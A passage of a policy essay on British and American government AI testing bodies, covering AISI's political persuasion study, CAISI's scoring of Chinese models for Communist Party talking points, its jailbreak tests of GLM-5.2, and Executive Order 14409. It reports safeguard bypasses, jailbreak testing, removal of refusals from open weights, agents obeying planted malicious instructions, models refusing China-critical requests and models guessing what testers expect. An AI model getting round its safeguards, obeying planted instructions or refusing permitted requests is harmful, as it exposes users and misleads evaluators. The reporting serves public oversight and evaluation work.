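The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, led the criticism. Its associate director Michael Birtwistle was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the remit, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that ignoring such risks could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organization Full Fact thought the government risked leaving decisions about training data to the biggest internet platforms.

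When Meyer asked who would monitor bias instead, the government did not answer before publication. Kyle's letter later cited the department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported developing ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and its work on "AI assurance", which was meant to ensure the economy adopted AI safely and responsibly. Neither sounds like a program that would test a new frontier model for bias.

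The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives the critics more support. After ten hearings, the parliamentary committee called the law "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but none coordinates the others, so people treated unfairly by an AI system may have no remedy. Its examples include systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The government missed the two-month deadline to respond.

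Part of the trouble is that "bias" has two meanings. Birtwistle and the committee are mainly worried about discrimination, meaning that a system treats some groups of people worse than others. An evaluator can investigate this by comparing how the system treats each group, although people disagree about which comparison is fair. The other meaning is political slant in a chatbot's answers, and this is what raises the fear of viewpoint control. Kyle excluded both kinds of bias, although excluding political slant would have been enough to keep the institute out of politics.

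Still, the critics have shown that somebody should test for discrimination, but not that it should be AISI, which sees unreleased models and works with the intelligence services. Many of the harms they describe also come from systems that a prison or a welfare office has bought for one purpose, while AISI mostly tests general-purpose models. The human rights committee wants a new AI regulator, which could take on discrimination without involving AISI.

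### The program after the change

AISI's main work continued as Kyle had said it would. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that AISI could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, but that its testers now needed longer to find a general method, which had once taken them a few minutes.

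Kyle also created a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home office, the UK's interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images. An evaluator who tests for such images has to judge a model's output by its content, but the criminal law already defines the offense, and the evaluator does not have to judge political opinions.

Kyle's letter kept the risk of AI escaping human control in the institute's remit, so Meyer's early impression that the change had moved the institute's focus away from that risk was wrong. In November 2026 AISI warned the prime minister that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

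Meyer also reported that the institute had stopped monitoring societal risks, but its research on politics continued under the heading "Human Influence". In September 2025 it published a study of people who use chatbots for political information, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a question that can't be answered without deciding which political information is correct.

### Testing political persuasion on 77,000 people

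The persuasion study began in December 2024, before the institute changed its name, and ran until May 2025. One of its senior authors was Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist whom the AI Safety Institute had hired to lead its work on societal impacts.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults through a website for paid research participants. Each person rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then chatted with one of 19 language models. The researchers had told the models to argue for a particular position using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts. Everyone then rated the same statements again. The researchers scored each model by the difference between its group's average final agreement and that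 of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The study used 707 positions, about half of them written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers chose 15 policy areas, such as immigration and healthcare, and had GPT-4o divide each area into six topics and write two liberal and two conservative positions on each topic. The other positions came from the polling company YouGov, and the researchers removed unsuitable items by hand.

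The most persuasive model without extra training was a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinion by almost 12 points. A conversation with another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Average gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
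|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of one from seven months earlier | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims, though many people had expected personalization to be the main danger. The claims also became less reliable as their number grew. The March version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time otherwise. False claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, since telling one model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

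The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These are large effects for conversations that averaged nine minutes. Participants could have left after two exchanges without losing their fee, and most stayed longer. But the models are long out of date, and it is unclear how many people would argue about politics with a chatbot if nobody had recruited them.

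### Would the score change if the sides changed?

Persuasion is a capability in the same sense as hacking, because the evaluator gives the model a task and measures how well the model does it. The conversations are about politics, but the scoring doesn't depend on which side the model argues.

If agreement with a new tax averages 50 in the control group, a model that argues for the tax and raises agreement to 60 scores 10. If the researchers tell it to argue against the tax and it lowers agreement to 40, it also scores 10. The researchers don't have to decide whether the tax is a good idea. By contrast, a model fails China's filing test if it argues for overthrowing the socialist system and passes if it argues for keeping it.

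This makes the study a capability evaluation, but only because the researchers included positions from both sides. If they had used only conservative positions, the score would have measured how well a model argues for conservatism. A company could then have lowered the score by training the model to argue badly for conservatives while leaving its liberal arguments alone. The balanced list guards against this, although GPT-4o wrote part of it, and a conservative reader might disagree with the model about which positions are conservative.

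Balance is harder to achieve with real campaigns. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of eight real UK petitions, had a model urge them to sign it, and measured how many did. The models had a sizable effect. Because they always argued for signing, the result depends more on the choice of petitions than it would if they had argued both for and against.

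Somebody could also use the data from a balanced study to measure a model's political slant, by comparing its scores for liberal and conservative positions. This would require no new conversations, and it is close to "deciding what counts as bias", which Kyle said the team doesn't do. A limit on criteria would therefore have to come with a limit on findings, such as a rule that evaluators report only the average across both sides.

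The accuracy scores already evaluate content. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and on a sample of 198 messages its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Rating accuracy doesn't have to favor either side, because a false statistic is false whoever cites it. But a biased fact-checker would be hard to detect by swapping the sides of a debate, because one side may really have worse evidence.

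None of this is a serious problem in published research. Hackenburg and colleagues released their code and replication materials, so a skeptic can check for slanted ratings. The problem would be serious if officials required a model to score well on the accuracy of its political claims before release, since they would then be enforcing their own view of the facts. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* moves slightly in that direction. It calls for monitoring persuasion in future frontier models, keeping accuracy a priority, and building safeguards that protect "democratic processes". These are only recommendations, and the article concedes that there is little evidence of anyone using chatbots for malicious persuasion at scale.

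A threshold for dangerous persuasion would also be hard to justify. Unlike breaking into a computer network, changing people's minds about housing policy is legal and a normal part of campaigning. Officials would need to show something worse than a large shift in opinion, such as deception, which EU rules attempt to do with the term "harmful manipulation". A limit on persuasiveness alone would still penalize models for arguing well about politics, even if it treated both political sides equally.

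Measuring persuasive power doesn't have to lead to content review, and AISI's study mostly avoided it. But the study also shows that Kyle's exclusion rules out little. AISI could test 707 political positions and check the truth of political claims without clearly breaking its promise, because the promise was only about what the institute would focus on.

### If the institute gains powers

There is no public sign that AISI has graded a model's political opinions, as its US counterpart has done with Chinese models. AISI's lack of power may have protected companies at least as much as the exclusion of bias and free speech from its mandate. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI can't compel a company to share a model and depends on the goodwill of the leading developers. A developer that disliked questions about its model's politics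 could stop cooperating.

That protection may soon disappear. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps that the government should close, including the lack of statutory access to models and of any power to restrict or halt their deployment. It also wants the government to define which harms and risks are acceptable. A narrow definition could give Kyle's exclusion of bias and free speech the force of law, but a vague one could bring political content back into the institute's remit as a security threat. Kyle himself described the institute's purpose as protecting people from those who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life".

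Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced four principles for AI on November 30, 2026, in an exchange published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The principles are human control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good", and none of them protects speech. Burnham also said that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", but did not say who would decide which actors are good. If Parliament lets officials act on that distinction, it will need to forbid them from considering a company's or a customer's politics, because a promise about the institute's focus wouldn't stop them.

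## The US center's reports on Chinese models, 2025–2026

CAISI, the US center, has graded the content of models' political answers, whereas Britain's institute has measured how well models argue about politics. Twice in 2025, CAISI scored Chinese models, with American ones for comparison, on how far they agreed with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and published the scores alongside its tests of hacking skill. Its reports on three more Chinese models between May and July 2026 did not cover politics.

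### Two clauses in the mandate

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. In a statement (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators and that AI would remain secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory".

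Under the same statement, one of the center's tasks is to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This clause covers both American and foreign models. "Such as" leaves the list open, but "demonstrable" at least implies that evaluators should be able to show the danger.

Another task is to assess security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems". The clause doesn't require the influence to be demonstrable, and it also covers "the possibility of backdoors". Its main limit is the developer's nationality, so the center may look for malign influence in Chinese models but has no reason under this clause to check American ones.

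Both clauses are still in force and appear on the center's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, on the site of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the center. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". The Commerce Department could remove the word "adversaries'" just as easily.

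### Counting talking points

American officials were grading Chinese models on their politics before CAISI published anything on the subject. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters story from July 2025, describes a joint effort by the State and Commerce departments. Officials asked the models standard lists of questions in Chinese and English. They scored whether each model engaged with a question and, if it did, how closely its answer followed Beijing's line. A State Department official said the departments might publish the results to warn about biased AI from a rival.

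CAISI published its first report on the Chinese company DeepSeek that September. It compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the political test used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. NIST's summary doesn't name who wrote the questions. It credits the private benchmarks to CAISI, working with academic institutions and other federal agencies. Given the memo, the State Department is a likely partner, but the two lists of questions may differ.

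The scoring is easier to follow in the center's next report, from December 2025, on the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking model. CAISI attached "narrative flags" to the questions, marking CCP talking points that an answer might repeat. A model's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of these points that it agrees with. For example, an answer that repeated one of a question's four flagged points would score 25%.

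NIST announced that the DeepSeek models "echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American ones. The underlying percentages were low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models scored 2% to 3%. V3.1's English score was therefore only about twice as high, and on 190 questions that gap is equivalent to about five answers that repeat every flagged point. The gap in Chinese is larger and harder to dismiss.

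Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and flags since the DeepSeek report and warned that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, so we can't conclude from them that Kimi was twice as censored as V3.1. On the new test in Chinese, Kimi scored about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

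The nonprofit SpeechMap.ai also found that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled model DeepSeek had released up to then, according to the China Media Project (2025).

### What the percentages depend on

In its first report the center emphasized narratives that were "inaccurate and misleading", but the score in the second counts agreement with "talking points", which are sometimes true. If a flag covered the claim that China has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, a model could lose marks for agreeing with a claim that most economists accept. Outsiders therefore need to see the flags to judge the score.

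Under the published definition, a model that declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings would score 0%, the same as a model that described them in full, because neither repeats any talking points. The earlier State and Commerce test dealt with this problem by separately recording whether a model engaged with the question.

Ozerov (2026) ran a similar test for the benchmarking company Vals AI, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, which lets readers choose how to count refusals. He put hundreds of questions to about 25 Chinese, American and other models. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to discuss politics, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and tended to endorse official positions instead. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favorable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English. Telling a model that a company in the United States was using it generally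 reduced its pro-China lean, as did running a Chinese model as a coding agent. Forcing yes-or-no answers changed the results, sometimes substantially, and models then reasoned much more often about which answer the tester expected.

A model has no single level of loyalty to Beijing for an evaluator to measure. Kimi's scores of 7% and 26% are both real, and an official could quote whichever suited their purpose.

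The results also depend on which copy of a model the evaluators test. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloadable weights on its own machines, and Ticong infers that the censorship is in the model itself and not in a filter on the company's service. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) offers some support by identifying an internal feature for "Chinese government alignment" in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. But *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers on China differed from those of other models, while answers from a version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. An American business that rents the model from a cloud provider may therefore get less propaganda than the center's score suggests.

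### The test disappears in 2026

| Model and date of report | What CAISI measured | Political test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Capabilities, cost, security, political narratives, adoption | 190 questions |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Capabilities, political narratives, adoption | Expanded set of questions and flags |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Capabilities, cost | None |
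| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Capabilities, security, safeguards | None |

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, although DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested a gap of about two months. The center had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly. It also reported that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. That finding was less convenient for the Commerce Department than the one in the first DeepSeek report, which Lutnick had greeted with the words "American AI dominates".

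The omitted political test could have shown a difference in how the models respond. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how often models comply with harmless political requests and with requests involving claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Pro complied 55 percentage points less often with the second kind. The smaller V4 Flash complied with 96% of the first kind and 18% of the second.

A fifth report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking. Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model, completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

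None of the three 2026 reports explains why the center dropped the political test. The center may have changed its mind about grading political answers, or it may just have been short of time or interested in other questions. The "malign foreign influence" clause still allows such a test, so the center could bring it back for the next Chinese model without anyone's approval.

### Thirty hacking requests and a private list of biology questions

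GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu. To test its safeguards against hacking, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits, sabotage, evading defenses and similar tasks. Every request had a clearly stated malicious or unauthorized purpose. If the purpose were ambiguous, helping might be legitimate, because security staff also write exploits to find holes in their own systems.

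The center sent each request as written and then again with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Other models graded whether GLM-5.2 had fully complied. The center also scored answers by counting relevant keywords, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then produce nothing useful. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in both rounds, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

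GLM-5.2 did much worse when the request didn't mention a crime. The center gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working exploits, and it never refused. A criminal could therefore get help by leaving out the motive. The 30 requests are a fair test of whether a model recognizes open malice, but they provide little evidence about whether it would stop an attacker.

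For biology, the center asked GLM-5.2 a private list of sensitive questions and scored how often it complied and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models but fewer than the other Chinese models. The graders didn't check whether its answers were right.

Ignoring accuracy spares the center from writing an answer key, which would itself be a dangerous document for questions about dangerous pathogens, and from declaring an official truth. The CCP alignment score, by contrast, requires someone to decide in advance which statements a good model should avoid.

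The drawback is that a detailed wrong answer counts the same as a detailed right one. Models have often given novices bad laboratory advice, so a high score may show that a model is willing to help without showing that its help is useful. The center would also need an accuracy score or an uplift trial to learn how much danger the answers add.

The other open question is which requests belong on the list. The rule for the hacking requests is public, and it excludes opinions about immigration or Taiwan because they aren't requests for help with an attack. For biology, the center says only that it selected "sensitive" queries. There is no sign that it chose any for political reasons, but outsiders can't check the selection against a rule.

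These scores also apply only to the model as Z.ai released it. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and alter its weights. CAISI warns that people who host the model themselves can remove its refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the CCP, puts the cost of removing refusals from a newer Z.ai model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

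### Why state censorship can be a security matter

All developers shape their models' answers, but the Chinese state requires developers to follow the party's line if they offer a chatbot to the public in China. A user in Ohio who asks one of these models about Xinjiang may receive an answer that a foreign government has effectively edited, without being told. Informing the public about this seems a reasonable job for a government, much as it might identify the owner of a foreign broadcaster.

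The two House committees go further, arguing that a company which adopts a model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it", including priorities and assumptions that shape how the model carries out tasks. Their investigation, which included Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor, found that American businesses were increasingly adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, good and easy to customize.

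Some of the distortions concern security rather than political opinion. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek answered questions about the safety of Chinese technology with polished assurances and left out documented hacking and espionage by China-based actors. Such answers could mislead an official deciding which equipment to buy.

The most worrying evidence concerns code. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt touched on subjects the CCP considers sensitive. If this holds for newer models, political training has made a product less safe even for people who never asked it a political question. The center could demonstrate this risk without grading the political content of a model's answers,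 by giving the model the same programming task with and without a mention of Tibet and counting the flaws in the code.

The security argument is weaker for the narrative score. CAISI never said what score would be dangerous, and it's hard to see how it could. Nobody knows how many Americans change their minds about the South China Sea because a chatbot repeats Beijing's claims. The House committees' example of damage presumably did not depend on a model's answers about Taiwan. It was a hacking campaign against South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

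Derived models also don't always keep the slant of the original. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model derived from it that answered that there was. Ozerov likewise found that some altered versions of Qwen are less slanted toward Beijing, although the original slant can still appear.

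### How the score could come home

The center had to test both Chinese and American models to report that the Chinese ones repeat more propaganda. That is good method, but it means a federal office has already graded the political answers of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The center could publish a ranking of American models without any new engineering. An administration that wanted a ranking on a domestic subject could replace the questions about China with questions about its own record, and flag its opponents' talking points instead of Beijing's.

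Even the existing subject overlaps with American politics, because some of the 190 questions concern China's foreign relations, on which Americans disagree. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning toward China if it agrees with official narratives, portrays the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or favors government authority. A private company is free to use that definition, but a government agency that penalized models for meeting it would be taking a side against Americans who sincerely hold some of those opinions. American courts have protected even foreign propaganda for the sake of people who want to read it.

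CAISI can't ban a model, but its findings reach people who might. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the first report would build support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices, and for future laws against "harmful AI programs". Keeping DeepSeek off government devices is a modest step, and the report's security findings could justify it without the political ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. But "harmful" can be interpreted broadly, as Loesel warned.

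The findings also lose their caveats when others cite them. Just Security's article says CAISI has found that alignment with the CCP is "deepening with every new Chinese model", in Chinese, English and other languages. But CAISI's report on Kimi, a newer model, found it relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

The article's proposal would extend the score beyond Chinese models. Its author, a former State Department official, wants the government and American developers to write standards for a trustworthy model. One measure would be "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", and the standards would apply to any model, "American or foreign". The standards would begin as voluntary guidance from NIST. Cloud companies and large customers would adopt them first, and federal purchasing rules would follow, just as an earlier NIST guide on protecting sensitive information became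 a condition of defense contracts.

The proposal aims to give businesses evidence instead of an arbitrary ban. Most of its measures, such as resistance to hijacking, have no political content, but the ideological measure would remove the one clear limit in the center's mandate. Ozerov found that some non-Chinese models occasionally repeat CCP narratives, and that OpenAI's most recent image model sometimes inserts official Chinese terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China. Under the proposed standard, an American company might have to correct such output to keep its federal customers. It might then decide it is safest to make its models more hostile to China in general.

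### Detecting censorship without an official answer

Some newer methods could document state censorship without asking officials to approve a version of events. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* measures how far a model's answers depart from those of other models. The study used 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and, as a control, 100 on topics sensitive in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 stood out only on the China questions, which suggests that its developer had treated China as a special case. The method has no answer key, but most of the comparison models were Western, and their consensus isn't neutral either. The study acknowledges that other baselines could give different results.

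*InfoOps Bench* compares how often each model complies with requests involving claims critical of China and with requests involving harmless claims, so evaluators can see whether it treats the subject differently without deciding what it should think of the Chinese government. Ten of the 19 models complied almost as often when a claim was critical of China as when it was harmless, so DeepSeek's much larger drop in compliance is hard to explain by general caution about politics. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the requests critical of China (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%).

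A government could still abuse such a test by choosing which subjects to compare. If it looked only for models that shield the Chinese government from criticism, it would miss one that shields the US government. Running the same comparison on criticism of several governments, including the evaluator's own, would make this abuse harder to hide.

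## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework for reviewing US models

CAISI published its findings on Chinese models, but the public learns much less when the government tests an American company's model before release. Executive Order 14409 has set the main rules for these reviews since June 2026, and it names hacking skill as the only criterion for deciding which models officials should see early. The White House has kept secret the framework that puts the order into practice.

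### From testing agreements to an order

Government testing of unreleased American models began with voluntary agreements that gave NIST access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out other frontier developers and didn't provide for telling the public about the tests. In early May 2026 the Commerce Department also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

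The White House wanted a more formal process, largely because Anthropic's Mythos had turned out to be so good at hacking. It invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on May 21, but called the event off about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on planes. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review could become de facto licensing. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

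Other Trump supporters wanted a stronger order. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged the president to make testing mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favored the order, argued that if it were canceled, officials would still get access to AI models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

Trump signed a version of the order on June 2. It cut the review period from 90 days in a leaked draft to 30. The order disclaims any licensing power in the same words as the draft, where the disclaimer had evidently not reassured Sacks.

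### What Section 3 limits

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), contains the rules for frontier models. It requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model is a *covered frontier model*. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides whether a model qualifies.

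The agencies must also design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model counts as covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who may use the model before other customers.

The restriction to cyber capability is the order's best protection against content review. It excludes political bias, persuasion, "harmful" output and even biological weapons. It is narrower than the center's mandate, which covers national security risks "such as" cyber and biological ones. An official would have to ignore the order's text to designate a model because of its answers about immigration. A president who wanted to add political criteria openly would have to sign another order.

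But the criterion only determines which models are covered. Section 3 doesn't limit what officials may test once they have a model, and it leaves the conditions of access, including restrictions on use, to the framework. Officials could therefore obtain a model because it is good at hacking and then ask it 190 questions about politics without violating the order. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face "more probing questions" about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

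Outsiders also can't check whether the classified benchmark measures only hacking, or whether the threshold is the same for every company. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn how its model scored, but it has no right to. Justice Brennan saw the same problem in Lakewood's newsrack permits, where without a visible standard nobody could tell whether a refusal was fair or motivated by a grudge.

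The NSA's expertise makes it unlikely to judge a chatbot's politics, which is somewhat reassuring. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, is more concerned about the agencies' capacity to do the testing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the three agencies jointly responsible for the testing process, has lost a third of its staff under Trump.

The order's 30-day limit on government access covers the period before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". News reports often describe it as the longest time the government can have a model before its public launch, but the order doesn't limit the time between the two releases. A model could spend 30 days with the government and then three months with selected companies without anyone violating the order.

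The order doesn't define a trusted partner or settle what happens if the developer and the officials disagree about one. The stated purpose of early access is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company easily fits that purpose. An official would have to stretch "secure innovation" a long way to include a party's campaign staff, but the public could object only if it knew the partners' names. Frazier and Rozenshtein considered this power over early access a tool for picking winners and losers, though they thought the security benefits were worth the risk.

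Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models, so an official can't cite the section in court as authority for blocking a release. Just Security argues that a president can't lawfully create such a requirement without a statute, so Trump gave up little power by accepting this limit.

The clause also doesn't limit agencies' powers under other laws, which Section 5 of the order expressly preserves. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export powers to force two Anthropic models off the market. Because the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity", a developer can't sue under it to stop officials from running a licensing system in practice, and would need to rely on the First Amendment or some other law.

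### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

The government's first known intervention in an OpenAI launch came before the framework existed. The agencies had until August 1 to finish it. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that only a small group of partners would get the company's next model, GPT-5.6, at first. The Information reports that Altman said the federal government had requested the limited release.

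The request came from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, according to Quartz (2026). The offices wanted to test the model's security before a wider release. OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners, and Altman wrote in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick that week.

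OpenAI began the preview on June 26, and Altman announced it with the words "Bad news". According to Cybersecurity Dive, the company said such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

The government's center tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that it would release the model to everyone two days later. The limited preview had lasted 13 days.

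Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". On this account, the government had only asked for time and offered its expertise, without approving or disapproving the launch.

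On the day the preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Center for American Progress, on the left, later reached the same conclusion, arguing that the steps together amounted to a licensing system even though no single step had created one.

The White House is right that no law required OpenAI to wait. Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI cooperated for its own reasons. Axios' source said OpenAI had worked with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April, without any known government order, so that selected organizations could look for security holes. A cautious company might do the same with any model good at hacking.

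But OpenAI said it had planned an open launch and changed the plan because of the request. It had also just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor to withdraw two models, and Lutnick, who runs the department, was discussing GPT-5.6 with Altman. The Supreme Court treated an official's power over the listener as one sign of coercion in the National Rifle Association's case, and the officials here had considerable power over OpenAI.

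"De facto licensing" fairly describes the 13-day preview, when, by Altman's account, a customer needed the government's approval to use the model. The term is harder to justify for the general launch, where the evidence is one anonymous source and a flat denial. Those two accounts may be compatible, because a White House official can sincerely believe that the government gave no permission while a company treats the end of government testing as permission to go ahead.

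The officials' known concern was narrow. DW describes it as advanced models' ability to find software flaws that foreign militaries or spies could exploit, which matches the criterion in Section 3. However, the agencies had not yet announced that they had finished the framework, and OpenAI complained that it and the government were working without concrete standards. Frazier and Rozenshtein had expected a back-channel process if Trump signed nothing, but one developed even though he had signed the order.

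### The center stops publishing

One week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results within the government. Some officials thought the order had assigned work that CAISI was already doing to a new group.

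Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on June 30. In the letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) published, he asked them to let the center publish as much of its research as possible, because developers of models and benchmarks would benefit. He also praised the center for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones.

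The reported pause evidently did not stop every publication. The center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, nine days after its staff finished it, and released a joint report with AISI on Kimi K3's hacking skill the same month. Both reports concerned Chinese companies' models. Anyone could already download one of the models, and the other's developer had promised to release the weights within days. Publishing the reports didn't risk exposing an American company's unreleased product. Officials most likely made an exception for such models, though they may instead have lifted the pause for a few weeks.

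The reports had stopped again by August, when members of Congress began asking why. By November the center, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

Some secrecy is reasonable when a company lends officials an unreleased model. But the center graded Chinese and American models on their politics in 2025, and the public knows this only because the center said so. If the center now added questions about American politics to a private review, outsiders would have no report to find them in.

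The center is also in a weak position to resist instructions it disagrees with. No statute sets out its responsibilities, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

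Two former government officials told the Associated Press (AP) that officials at the center were asked in the autumn to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals against current staff. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

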